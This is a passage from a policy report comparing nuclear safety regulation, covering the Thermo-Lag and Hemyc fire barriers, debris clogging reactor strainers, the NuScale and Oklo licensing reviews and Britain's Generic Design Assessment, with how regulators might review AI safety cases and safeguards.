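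Texas Utilities then ran full-scale tests of barriers for Comanche Peak from 17 to 23 June 1992. The NRC (1992) reported that the results raised doubts about whether the material could serve even as a one-hour barrier. On 24 June the agency issued *Bulletin 92-01* (1992), which covered wide cable trays and small conduits. The bulletin asked plants to identify where they used the barriers, and plants had to take compensatory measures, such as posting people to watch for fires. The agency issued a supplement in August after further tests. It also had NIST test small panels of both ratings, and the NRC's *Generic Letter 92-08* (1992) reported that these tests raised more concerns.

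### The Inspector General's report and the repairs

In August 1992 the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on how its staff had handled Thermo-Lag. According to a subsequent inquiry by the same office, the staff had accepted test results that supposedly met the required standards but that investigators later found had been falsified. A federal jury acquitted Thermal Science and Feldman of all criminal charges in 1995. In 1999 the NRC ordered the company to pay $900,000 in civil penalties for nine violations, all of which the company denied.

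Murley (1992), the head of the NRC's reactor office, did not contest the Inspector General's findings. *Planned Actions to Address the Issues from the Office of Inspector General's Report* acknowledged "shallow reviews", poor follow-up of earlier warnings and weak involvement by managers. At a congressional hearing the following year, the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, quoted a staff finding that these failures had delayed action by at least three to five years. Some staff had been reluctant to pursue fire concerns because they seldom thought them serious. According to *Written Testimony of Paul Gunter*, Congressman John Dingell blamed a "curious blind faith" in the industry's assurances at the same hearing.

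Murley planned to spend about $850,000 on three large fire tests and one test of cable current at Sandia National Laboratories. Trained installers would build the fire specimens to Thermal Science's published instructions, which would make it hard for the company to blame poor workmanship again. Another $100,000 would pay for NIST's help. The NRC expected to spend seven staff-years on the technical issues, including three on inspecting plants.

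The industry ran its own test programme for Thermo-Lag fire barriers, but NRC staff disagreed with the organisers over where to put the temperature sensors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the dispute, and the organisers agreed to follow the staff's recommendations, according to the NRC's *Thermo-Lag Fire Barriers*. A sensor's position can determine whether a barrier passes, so a regulator that leaves testing to industry should settle such details before the test starts.

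Repairs took years. In October 1996 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group critical of nuclear power, responded to the proposed fine by saying that the barriers remained in 46 plants (NIRS 1996). NIRS later pointed out that in April 1998, nearly six years after the first bulletin, the owner of the Crystal River plant in Florida was still sending the NRC revised schedules for its fire-protection work.

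### A failed test that led nowhere

After Thermo-Lag, the NRC decided to check other fire barriers. One was Hemyc, a ceramic-fibre wrap that the staff had approved for the Waterford plant in 1983 after reviewing a manufacturer's test report from Spain. On 17 September 1993 NIST tested a small sample for the NRC. The sample was supposed to last an hour but lasted 23 minutes.

NRC officials later said that such a small test could not settle the barrier's rating but should have led to further tests. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found no record of any follow-up, only a 1995 status report to the agency's commissioners, which said that preliminary reviews had revealed no problems similar to those with Thermo-Lag. The investigators also found no notice to plants between 1993 and 2004 about Hemyc's fire tests. A senior manager explained that Thermo-Lag had taken priority because far more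 plants used it.

Inspectors at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina raised the issue again in 1999. They noticed that the manufacturer's tests had monitored whether the cables still worked, but the NRC's criterion was the temperature inside the barrier. In 2000, headquarters staff re-examined the Spanish report they had accepted in 1983 and found it "inconclusive to qualify" Hemyc for one hour. An NRC engineer who read the manufacturer's reports in 2005 noticed that some specimens had apparently cooled while the furnace was heating them.

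The NRC asked the industry to address Hemyc voluntarily. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, declined in 2001, arguing that plants complied with the rules because the NRC had already accepted the original tests. NRC staff then arranged their own tests, which were repeatedly delayed, partly because funding was uncertain. Sandia ran a full-scale test in March 2005, and Hemyc failed to last the hour. The NRC notified plants a week later, more than 11 years after the NIST test.

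The delay would have been shorter if a rule had required a larger test after a failed screening test, and if money had been set aside to pay for it. The industry's answer in 2001 also shows how an old approval can itself make correction harder. A regulator that approves a generic AI safety case should state in the approval that new test results can lead to its suspension, even if the developer has followed every original condition.

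### Debris in the cooling water

Generic Safety Issue 191 concerned pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the United States. If a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps first draw cooling water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. By then the jet from the broken pipe may have torn insulation off nearby equipment. Fibres, paint and dust drift towards the pumps and form a mat on the strainers in front of them.

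Water loses pressure as it passes through the mat. Engineers measure this loss, and the pressure available at the pump, as an equivalent height of water, or head. A pump works properly only if

*available head − head lost across the strainer ≥ head the pump requires*.

The NRC had already concluded in 1985 that its usual assumption of a half-blocked strainer was inadequate, but it did not require existing plants to change. In July 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden. The escaping steam stripped insulation from the pipes, and the debris clogged strainers within about an hour. The NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 in 1996, and in September 2004 it asked owners of pressurised-water reactors to analyse their strainers and finish any changes by the end of 2007.

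NEI had submitted a generic method, known as NEI 04-07, that May. An owner using it chooses the break that would cause the most trouble, estimates how much material the jet would destroy and how much of it would reach the strainer, and then calculates the lost head. The destroyed material comes from a "zone of influence", usually a sphere whose radius is a multiple of the broken pipe's diameter. The NRC staff approved the method in December 2004 with changes. For example, the industry had based some of its estimates on tests with jets of air, so the staff lowered the assumed break-up pressure of insulation by 40 per cent to allow for the mixture of steam and water in a real accident.

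Chemical effects were harder to assess by analysis alone. After a pipe break, hot water containing boric acid and other chemicals would wash over metal, concrete and insulation for weeks. In 2003, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had raised the possibility that products of the resulting chemical reactions could add to the blockage. NEI 04-07 gave owners no settled way to calculate the effect of these products, and the staff left the matter to experiments.

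The NRC and the industry, through EPRI, shared the cost of five tests that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran at the University of New Mexico. In each, researchers put samples of metal, concrete and insulation into a tank of about 250 gallons and circulated the water at 60°C for 30 days. They varied the insulation and the chemical used to control acidity. In one test with fibreglass and sodium hydroxide, aluminium dissolved and a white solid formed as samples of the water cooled. In another, calcium from calcium silicate insulation reacted with trisodium phosphate, which many plants stored in the building to make the water less acidic. The reaction produced calcium phosphate, a fine white material.

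These tests showed which substances could form, but not how much they would block a strainer. Argonne National Laboratory tested that separately for the NRC by pumping water through beds of fibre. Calcium phosphate sharply increased the head loss, and the NRC warned plants in September 2005. Some owners later switched to a different chemical to control acidity, which they would have had little reason to consider from the original debris estimates.

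The owners' group worked with Westinghouse to turn the new data into further generic reports, which carry WCAP numbers. The staff reviewed these through the topical report process and sent rounds of requests for additional information.

| Report | Subject | First version | NRC evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEI 04-07 | Debris and strainer blockage | May 2004 | December 2004 |
| WCAP-16406 | Wear and blockage beyond the strainer | 2005 | December 2007 |
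| WCAP-16530 | Chemical products | Early 2006 | December 2007 |
| WCAP-16793 | Debris that reaches the fuel | 2007 | April 2013 |

Large strainers had reduced one danger, but fine fibres could still pass through them and collect in the fuel. The report on this problem took about six years and two revisions. It eventually set a limit of 15 grams of fibre for each fuel assembly, the bundle of fuel rods in the core.

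Some of the longest arguments were over the zone of influence. Another Westinghouse report, WCAP-16710, used jet tests to argue that the radius for one common fibreglass insulation should fall from 17 pipe diameters to 5. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, this would have cut the zone to about a fortieth of its size, since (5/17)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.025. The staff questioned whether results from the small test jets applied to a real break in a reactor, and in 2010 they declined to accept such reductions.

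### What the checking cost, and when it happened

If the NRC had relied on documents alone, it would have kept Thermo-Lag's one-hour and three-hour ratings, because it had accepted reports supporting both. For the strainers, it would probably have argued with the industry about quantities of fibre and dust, then added a margin for chemistry without knowing whether it was large enough.

The timing of the tests made a large difference. With Thermo-Lag, the NRC's own tests came about ten years after the first approval, when the material was already on the walls and cable trays of dozens of plants. The planned $850,000 for tests at Sandia was small compared with the cost of the inspections and repairs that followed. With the strainers, the chemical tests started within months of the industry's guidance. Even that was late for some owners, who had to design strainers before they had an approved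 way to account for chemistry, because the NRC finished its evaluation of the main chemical report in December 2007, the month plants were due to complete their changes.

Owners objected that they had already installed much larger strainers, many more than ten times the old size, and that the staff kept adding one cautious assumption to another. Removing more insulation would also expose workers to radiation, for what owners considered a small gain in safety. The staff answered that the larger strainers and other precautions justified letting plants run in the meantime, but that owners still had to show that cooling would work, which calculations could not yet do. In December 2010 the commissioners gave the industry more time for testing and told the staff to consider other ways to resolve the issue. The NRC closed the generic issue in 2019, 23 years after opening it, while reviews of individual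 plants continued.

The owners had a fair point about the schedule. A regulator can avoid part of the problem by deciding which tests a generic document needs before setting a deadline for its use. For an AI safeguard, the regulator would start its own attacks when the developer submits its case. If it waited for the developer's last written answer, the system could already be in use before the tests were finished.

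## NuScale and Oklo: questions, refusals and the cost of review

Experiments settled some of the arguments over cooling water, but regulators conduct much of a review through written requests for additional information. Industry groups say these requests cause needless delay, while NRC staff say incomplete applications make them necessary. Reviews of two new reactor designs offer evidence for both views. The NRC approved NuScale Power's small reactor design in 2020, after nearly three and a half years. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a start-up with an even smaller reactor, before a full technical review had begun.

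### What a question must contain

Under the NRC's office instruction LIC-115, *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), a reviewer who asks a question cites the relevant rule or acceptance criterion, describes the problem and where it appears in the application, and states what information would resolve it. The reviewer should also explain why the answer matters.

LIC-115 includes an example question about a plant whose owner no longer expected to find 11 radioactive substances in the air around its spent fuel. The table shows it beside an invented question about the misuse case.

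| Element | Model question in LIC-115 | Invented question about the misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Rules limiting workers' exposure to radiation | The developer must show that added risk stays below T |
| Problem | The plant's current safety report counts these substances as present in very low quantities, and it is unclear why the new application drops them | The red team had twelve members, but the file has curves for nine |
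| Why it matters | High concentrations could expose workers and complicate refuelling | The missing members may have broken the safeguards fastest |
| Request | Explain the assumptions and how the owner reached this conclusion | Supply the other three curves and explain why the file left them out |

Staff should not ask for information that is already on the docket, request a full report when they need only one calculation, or pursue "zero risk". They ask about a requirement that an applicant has ignored even when the risk is low. But low risk can be a reason to drop a question if the applicant has addressed the requirement and the reviewer merely wants more detail.

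An AI regulator would struggle to cite a rule for every question, because few binding rules specify what a safeguard must achieve. It could instead base its questions on the developer's own claims and assumptions. For example, a developer who assumes that red-teamers are more skilled than novices could hardly object to a reviewer asking for evidence of that.

When an applicant cites generically approved material, LIC-115 limits staff to checking the conditions and matters specific to the plant. A reviewer who doubts the generic approval must promptly raise the concern with managers, who consider it under the NRC's rules on imposing new requirements. This gives applicants the predictability they were promised, but the reviewer most likely to notice a mistake can't reopen the subject alone.

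### Approvals, deadlines and audits

A technical branch chief approves each question, normally after reading the draft evaluation and its gaps. The project manager then sends the applicant the draft question and offers a call to clarify the wording. The applicant may not try out answers on a private call, because technical discussion belongs in a public meeting. The final question follows within five business days, or three for a design certification.

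Applicants normally have 30 days to answer the NRC's questions. Branch chiefs can allow up to 60 days, and division managers must approve anything longer. For topical reports, the NRC and the applicant agree on a date. The NRC may deny an application if the applicant does not answer in time. Staff should try to limit each technical branch to one round of questions. Before sending a second round on the same subject, they must consider whether a meeting, call or audit would work better, and division managers must agree to the new questions.

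An audit is more useful than a written question when staff don't yet know which record they need, because it can replace a series of exploratory questions. Staff can look through the applicant's calculations, procedures and test results without keeping copies. If they find something they intend to rely on, they ask the applicant to put the relevant part on the docket. They can send a request for confirmation of a simple fact they saw in the records, such as the maximum operating temperature.

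This arrangement would suit AI safeguards, because developers have good reason not to send out complete collections of working jailbreaks. Reviewers could read the attack logs on the developer's premises and then request a written summary of the results that support their finding, but they would have to choose which logs they read.

### NuScale's review

NuScale designed a small pressurised-water reactor that moves cooling water through the core by natural circulation, without pumps. On 31 December 2016, the company applied for a design certification, which allows later applicants to build the reactor without having the NRC review the approved design again. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and issued its final safety evaluation in August 2020.

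NuScale and the NRC both published accounts of the review. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), by NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs, gives the company's view. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) gives the staff's view. The page count below comes from *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power.

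| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 12,000 pages | Breakthrough Institute |
| Time from acceptance to final evaluation | 41 months | Bergman |
| Review effort | More than 250,000 hours | Bergman |
| Documents open to review or audit | About 2 million pages | Bergman |
| Test data | About 100 gigabytes | Bergman |
| Advisory committee meetings | About 40, lasting 440 hours in total | Bergman |
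| "Highly challenging" issues | 29 | NRC |
| Answers within the agreed 60 days | About 70% for the application and 80% for related topical reports | NRC |
| Cost of preparing and reviewing the application | More than $500 million | Bergman |

If all the review hours were the NRC's, they would equal roughly 140 years of full-time work, or about 40 people for the whole period. The $500 million includes NuScale's own work on the application, so it is much more than the NRC's bill. The staff's account gives no total for fees, questions or audits. The industry body NEI complained in 2021 that NRC fees were heading towards $100 million for each new design. It proposed a target of less than $10 million and two years.

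NuScale had not finished some important parts of the design when it applied. Its emergency cooling system used a new kind of valve with a device to stop it from opening by accident, and the company was still testing that device during the review. The test results led to many design changes and more analysis. NuScale also had to address the risk that boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, would become unevenly distributed after an accident and allow the reaction to restart. The regulator's staff had to review the new material and redo some of their own calculations.

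An AI developer could create the same problem by replacing a classifier halfway through a review. The NRC now wants applicants to list, when they apply, everything that is unfinished or likely to change, and to say when they will supply the missing data. An AI regulator could ask for the same information and require the developer to identify the exact version of each safeguard under review.

The NRC staff also found faults in their own work. They had sometimes sent written questions when an audit should have come first. Different branches had reviewed their own parts of the design without always knowing how much each part mattered to overall safety. For example, NuScale claimed that its reactor could stay safe without any outside or safety-grade electrical supply, so staff could not judge the chapter on electrical power until they understood the cooling systems and accident analysis. The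 staff recommended smaller teams with experts from several fields, who would start work before the application arrives.

The NRC also controlled costs poorly. It set a 42-month schedule but gave NuScale no estimate of the resources needed. Its tracking system did not closely link hours spent to work completed, so the review exceeded internal estimates before managers dealt with the problem. Staff later checked spending every two weeks and closed the charge codes for finished work.

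### Issues left for later applicants

According to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*, the NRC excluded three subjects from its approval: the design of a shield wall, leakage from equipment that monitors combustible gas, and the strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes. A later applicant would have to resolve them.

NuScale thought some of these exclusions were unnecessary. Bergman argued that earlier applicants had been allowed to leave the details of shielding around pipes until the final design. NuScale would not accept a new binding requirement on those details, so the staff left them out of the approval. Bergman said the company often gave in on other points to keep the review moving, even when its engineers saw no safety benefit.

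Excluding a subject is more honest than approving it with a vague condition. For example, a regulator could accept a developer's account bans and text classifiers while stating that it had made no finding about images. It would have to state the exclusion prominently, as with the unreviewed chapters of the TRISO report.

NuScale also wanted a neutral decision-maker to settle disputes with staff. The NRC replied that applicants could already go to senior managers or the commissioners, and that a formal appeal would take more time and money. Gilbert, White and Greenwald (2021), in *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization*, supported NuScale's proposal, citing a dispute over whether Toshiba's stake in a planned Texas plant amounted to foreign control. NRC staff rejected the application on those grounds near the end of their review, but a licensing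 board disagreed in 2014 and the commissioners upheld the board's decision in 2015. By then the issue had been open for about four years, and the project had spent more than a billion dollars.

A short written appeal seems worth the cost for disputes of that size. It would also put the developer's arguments on record and let outsiders see whether a manager had overruled the technical staff, and why.

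### Why the NRC refused Oklo

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build and run the Aurora, a micro-reactor cooled by heat pipes, at Idaho National Laboratory. Oklo had held only limited discussions with the NRC beforehand. When NRC staff checked the application for completeness, they found too many gaps to set a schedule for the full review, but they accepted it in June under a new two-step process. Staff expected the first step, in which Oklo would supply the missing information, to take five months.

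According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), two subjects remained unresolved:

- **The maximum credible accident.** This is the worst accident that the designer considers realistic. Oklo had a new method for choosing it but did not explain in enough detail how it had reached its results.
- **Safety classification.** This decides which equipment must meet the strictest standards. Oklo claimed that it needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

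Other parts of the review depended on these answers. If Oklo had left out a plausible accident, staff could have checked every later calculation and still missed the danger. Oklo's claim about equipment might have been right for such a small reactor, but it needed unusually strong evidence because accepting it would have removed so many requirements.

The staff held public meetings in August 2020, sent written questions in September and opened audits in October. Oklo answered on 30 October. The staff said the company's answers and documents helped them understand the approach but were not enough to define the scope of a full review. In December Oklo asked them to pause the review and stop preparing questions. It later decided to answer through two generic topical reports, one on choosing the maximum credible accident and one on its licensing method, including the classification of equipment.

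The NRC received the reports in July 2021. Its staff found that they contained concepts rather than methods others could repeat, and left many issues to future applicants. Staff listed five areas where the accident report needed more information and three for the licensing report. Oklo proposed, among other changes, to make an approved quality assurance programme a condition of using the accident method. Staff replied that this did not seem specific enough to help a user apply the method. Oklo sent revised versions in October, but the NRC decided that they added nothing substantive and declined to start a technical review of either report.

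A generic AI safety case could fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer wrote that it would "identify credible misuse pathways using expert judgement". Two teams could follow that instruction and produce different lists. Before accepting the case, the regulator could give the method to a separate team and compare the results.

On 6 January 2022 the NRC refused both reports and denied the application "without prejudice", having decided only that the information was inadequate. The NRC (2022) announced that it had made no safety findings about the Aurora design and that Oklo could apply again with a complete application. The formal denial notice, *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (2022), also gave Oklo a chance to demand a hearing. Oklo instead returned to discussions with the agency, and in September 2022 it submitted a plan for preparing a new application.

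The NRC's normal procedure would probably have ended the process sooner. When an application has major gaps, staff usually tell the applicant what is missing and allow up to about six months to fix it before deciding whether to accept the application. By accepting Oklo's application early, they committed themselves to a review they couldn't schedule. The process took 22 months, although Oklo had asked for the technical review to stop for much of that time.

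Refusing for lack of information works in nuclear regulation because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. But if an AI law allowed a release unless the regulator objected within a set period, a developer could benefit from giving incomplete answers. That period should start only when the regulator has accepted the safety case as complete.

### Do the questions cause the delay?

A 2021 audit by the NRC's Inspector General lends some support to industry's complaint. It examined the questions staff asked when licensing spent nuclear fuel and found that staff did not share a consistent understanding of how to take risk into account when writing them. LIC-115 now has examples to help reviewers decide when a low-risk issue is not worth a question. Staff also admit in their account of the NuScale review that some early questions lacked the emphasis on safety significance and clarity that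 came later.

In Reuters Events' *NuScale outlines 'challenges' faced in meeting NRC regulations on SMR design*, NuScale's chief commercial officer blamed much of the difficulty on the NRC's limited experience with new designs. This would be a bigger problem for AI, where a new regulator might not be familiar with any designs.

The staff's case is stronger for Oklo, whose missing information was about the accidents its reactor might have. It also has merit for NuScale, because NuScale was still testing and redesigning safety equipment during the review. Late answers were often about the hardest issues, and they delayed the staff's draft evaluations.

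Gilbert and colleagues blame both sides and want the NRC to limit itself to one or two rounds of questions. That is a reasonable target, but a strict cap would reward an applicant for answering vaguely until the rounds ran out. They report that safety reviews of earlier designs took between 42 and 63 months, but these figures can't settle the dispute either because, as they note, company decisions and changes in regulation could explain some of the differences.

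The number of questions a regulator asks is a poor measure of how useful they were, since one question about a valve might lead to a redesign while twenty about document references might change nothing. An AI regulator could record whether each question led the developer to change the system, add evidence, correct an error or do none of these. After a few reviews, it would know which kinds of question to stop asking.

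### Faster deadlines and fewer staff

The NRC was already losing staff during NuScale's first review. Its Office of New Reactors used about 266 staff-years in the 2018 financial year and expected to use 225 the next year, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2019). The agency as a whole expected to fall from about 3,070 staff-years to 2,940.

Congress tried to make reviews faster and cheaper with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Act lowered hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants and gave the NRC more freedom to hire and pay specialists. It also set deadlines for some applications that use an already licensed design at or next to an existing nuclear site. For these, staff have 18 months to finish the technical review, and the agency has 25 months to reach a final decision.

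Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, called for much broader limits. It directed the NRC to write rules requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. NuScale's first review took more than twice as long as the new 18-month limit. The order also called for a reorganisation that could include job cuts, and for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to shrink to the minimum the law requires.

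The order uses fixed fee caps to enforce the deadlines. The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), which instructs staff on how to apply them, took effect on 25 August 2026. A cap protects applicants from paying for an inefficient review, but it could discourage staff from asking a necessary question late in the review, because the agency might be unable to charge for the extra work. A developer with a poor application would also pay less of the cost of resolving its problems.

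Recent reviews have been much quicker. NuScale applied again with a more powerful version of its reactor, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, about 22 months after accepting the application and ahead of its July target. NRC staff already knew the basic design and had checked a draft before NuScale applied. ANS's *NRC comments on NuScale's draft application for SMR design* (2022) reported that they identified "several challenging and/or significant issues" in the draft. That preparation probably helped, but the 22 months don't include it. NEI had warned in 2021 that work before an application could become a hidden extension of the review.

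In December 2025 the NRC also finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. The commissioners authorised construction in March 2026. This was a new type of commercial plant for the agency, so the review is better evidence than NuScale's second review that the NRC can work quickly. But TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, and staff can leave some questions until they review that application.

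The evidence on independence is more worrying. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced her resignation the next month. A reviewer who sees a commissioner lose his job may be more reluctant to recommend a refusal that the White House would dislike. Fast approvals under these conditions don't prove that staff ignored safety problems, and the agency still publishes its evaluations.

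The new deadlines also make the old argument about questions matter more in practice, because under the order, the NRC's rules should stop the clock only when the applicant is at fault. Each time an answer is late, staff and the applicant may now have to argue over whether the application had too little detail or the question was unnecessary.

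## Britain's Generic Design Assessment

Britain's rough equivalent of NuScale's design certification is the Generic Design Assessment, in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines a reactor design before anyone has to choose a site for it. The environment agencies assess the design's environmental effects at the same time. The process grew out of the government's 2006 Energy Review. It is voluntary, since a company can apply directly for a site licence. But ONR expects most designers to use it because they can learn about serious objections while changes are still cheap.

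Four designs have completed the process, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024):

| Design | Started | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 | 2012 |
| AP1000 | 2007 | 2017, after a pause of several years |
| UK ABWR | 2013 | 2017 |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 | 2022 |

Two other designs entered in 2007, but their designers withdrew them partway through.

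### The three steps

Before an assessment can begin, a minister must ask the regulators for it, and the designer must sign an agreement to pay ONR's costs. Foreign governments may also have to give assurances about export licences. ONR still decides for itself whether to go ahead.

| Step | Planned time | What the designer submits | What ONR examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | An overview of the design, its main safety claims, other regulators' findings, assumed site conditions and known gaps against British expectations | The proposed scope, the designer's procedures and its plan for filling the gaps |
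| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | The safety case documents agreed in Step 1, with extra material to fill the gaps | The main claims and methods, to find any "showstoppers" |
| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Supporting evidence, and an explanation of how a future operator could use the case | Samples of the evidence |

These times assume that the designer submits good documents on time. For example, Step 1 for GE-Hitachi's BWRX-300 began in January 2024 and took about 11 months, according to ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the GE Hitachi BWRX-300 Step 1 Summary Report* (2024).

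A full assessment covers 22 technical topics, from chemistry to human factors, and each step starts only when the designer and ONR are ready in all of them. One late topic can therefore delay the others, but waiting lets reviewers avoid the problem NRC staff had with NuScale's electrical chapter.

During Step 2 the designer also freezes the design on an agreed date. It lists every document that defines the plant, and the safety case must match that list. The designer can still propose changes, but it must sort them by possible effect on safety and tell ONR about the important ones. ONR can refuse to include a late change in the assessment.

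### Why ONR will not assess a safety system alone

A designer can ask for a narrower assessment, but ONR accepts only what it calls a "meaningful" scope. For example, it would assess one module of a multi-module reactor, but it would not give full approval without examining how the modules affect one another. It would also check an early concept for problems that could prevent approval, stopping after Step 2.

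ONR would refuse to assess a control and instrumentation system by itself. According to its guidance, reviewers would lack the context for a balanced judgement without the rest of the design, and ONR is not in a position to qualify equipment for use in a range of applications. The American regulator, by contrast, approves topical reports on subjects of about that scope.

A generic safety case for AI safeguards would be much more like a topical report than a British design assessment. ONR's refusal supports Feakins and colleagues, who object to splitting up AI safety cases. But the refusal rests partly on what a reviewer can learn from the submission, so a developer could address some of the concern by describing the models, users and tools the safeguard was designed for. A classifier submitted without that information would be a poor candidate for approval.

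### What approval means

At the end of Step 3, ONR can reach one of these decisions on a full design:

- **Design Acceptance Confirmation:** ONR is confident that a company could build and operate the design safely and securely on a suitable British site.
- **Interim confirmation:** ONR is largely satisfied, but the designer must still resolve significant problems, known as GDA issues. It needs a credible plan for each one, and nobody can start safety-related construction until they are resolved.
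- **No confirmation:** The design or its safety case has a serious and unacceptable shortfall.

For a narrower scope, ONR issues only a statement of what it examined and what still needs scrutiny.

None of these decisions is legally binding. According to ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an earlier edition of the guidance, they last ten years, and ONR must reconsider them if new information undermines the assessment. To renew a decision, the designer reviews its safety case as the operator of an existing plant would, and may have to improve the design. A decision about an AI safeguard should last far less than ten years.

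ONR does not repeat its generic assessment at the site stage unless the design changes. The operator still needs a site licence, and then separate permission to start building. The operator also inherits "assessment findings", which are questions that ONR could not reasonably expect the designer to answer. Some depend on the operator's choices or on the site, and others need tests on equipment not yet manufactured.

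ONR assesses a plant without a specific site by asking the designer to define a "generic site envelope", a set of assumed conditions such as earthquakes, extreme weather and the number of people living nearby. ONR prefers conditions severe enough to cover many possible sites. If the designer uses one real site, ONR has to revisit the assessment for every other location. An AI developer could similarly define an envelope for its safeguard by stating the most capable model, the widest access to tools and the most skilled attackers that the evidence covers.

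### Three grades of question

An American request for additional information explains why the reviewer is asking, but ONR also grades its questions by how serious the problem appears to be:

| Grade | Meaning | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | ONR wants clarification or more information and does not necessarily suspect a fault | Answer |
| Regulatory observation | ONR sees a potential shortfall that will take new work to fix | Agree a resolution plan and carry out the actions |
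| Regulatory issue | ONR sees a serious shortfall that could prevent approval | Agree a resolution plan and carry out the actions |

If the designer answers a query poorly, ONR can escalate it to an observation or an issue. ONR can also raise an observation or an issue without sending a query first. The designer's resolution plan describes the work, how long it will take and which parts of the safety case will change. The designer may later choose another way to solve the problem.

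ONR publishes the observations, the issues and the plans, with sensitive material removed. Outsiders can use the grades to see which problems the regulator thought might keep the design from being accepted, without having to read hundreds of routine questions. The grades also give managers a better measure of progress than the total number of questions.

### The spent-fuel observation

The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese design that CGN, EDF and a partner company proposed for Britain. Its reference plant, Unit 3 at Fangchenggang, did not include long-term storage for spent fuel, so the designer had to add it to the UK design.

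The designer proposed to dry the used fuel assemblies, seal them in welded canisters and keep the canisters in concrete silos for up to 100 years. Workers would pack the fuel inside the reactor's existing fuel building, then move it to a new store. In October 2018 ONR and the Environment Agency wrote to the designer, asking it to identify the main hazards, the equipment that would control them and any reasonable changes to the existing design.

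The designer also had to show that it could reduce the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the central test in British safety law. The companion volume of technical guidance, also titled *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), explains that following established good practice is often enough to pass this test. Where good practice is unclear, the designer must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

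ONR read four documents and was not satisfied. On 23 September 2020 it sent observation RO-UKHPR1000-0050, published as ONR's *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020), which lists five shortfalls:

| Submission | What it covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching analysis | The power, gas and water that packing and storage would need | A conclusion on whether further improvements to the fuel building would cost grossly more than they were worth |
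| Preliminary safety evaluation | Events that could start an accident | Consistency with the way the rest of the safety case described such events |
| Store design | Equipment and its safety functions | A link between the equipment and the faults it had to control |
| ALARP demonstration | A summary pointing to the other documents | An overall conclusion on why the designer could make the risks low enough |
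| All four | | Evidence that the design respected the limits needed to protect the fuel's cladding |

The last gap was probably the most important, because the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, is the first barrier to a release of radioactive material. ONR said it could not yet judge whether the designer had justified the storage method, but it did not conclude that the method was unsafe.

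The observation contained three actions. The designer had to analyse the hazards and possible faults in the fuel building, then state clearly whether any further improvements there were reasonably practicable. It also had to analyse the new store and show that later designers could modify it. ONR expected less detail about the store, which was at an early stage, than about the fuel building. ONR left out risks from lifting heavy loads because it had already raised them in another observation, *Spent Fuel Building* (2019).

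ONR wanted an agreed plan by 30 October. In UK HPR1000's *Regulatory Observation Resolution Plan RO-UKHPR1000-0050*, the designer aimed to close the matter by 31 May 2021. UK HPR1000's *Pre-Construction Safety Report Chapter 29 Interim Storage of Spent Fuel* (2022), part of the final safety case, has the kind of section that was missing in 2020, with an overall ALARP assessment, a more specific one and a separate conclusion. In its final assessment, ONR found that the designer had identified suitable parameters for the operating limits and that these parameters met the expectations in the observation. ONR accepted that the limits themselves could wait for the detailed design of the equipment.

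An AI developer could easily submit a document like the first ALARP demonstration. It might summarise its red-team report, its classifier tests and its policy on account bans, and refer the reader to each one, without arguing that the safeguards together keep the risk below the threshold. Even if a reviewer found every reference accurate, it would be useful to ask the developer for the missing conclusion and for a table showing which safeguard stops which kind of attack.

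### Sampling, contractors and cost

ONR reads the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, then examines selected parts in depth. Inspectors take most samples from areas where a mistake would be very serious, and some from less important areas or places where the risks seem poorly controlled. They use the samples partly to find weaknesses that may affect the whole case, so a fault in one calculation might lead them to ask how the designer checks all its calculations.

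ONR tells the designer what it intends to sample so that the designer can schedule its submissions. This saves time, but it also lets a company put its best people on the parts that the regulator will read. ONR warns designers not to treat the sample as the limit of their work. An AI regulator should keep part of its sample secret until the documents have arrived, especially for attack logs and test results, which a developer can tidy up after recording them.

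ONR can also carry out confirmatory analysis in Steps 2 and 3, even when the designer's analysis looks complete. It may hire technical support contractors, including foreign organisations, for specialist work. The designer must arrange for these contractors to see confidential material, including information that belongs to other companies. The contractors advise ONR, which makes every regulatory decision.

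The designer pays for all of this, including the contractors and any research ONR commissions to check a claim. ONR will not begin without a cost-recovery agreement, which should preferably cover every step. The designer's own costs are usually much higher than ONR's charges, according to the 2019 guidance. ONR also has to commit a team of specialists for several years.

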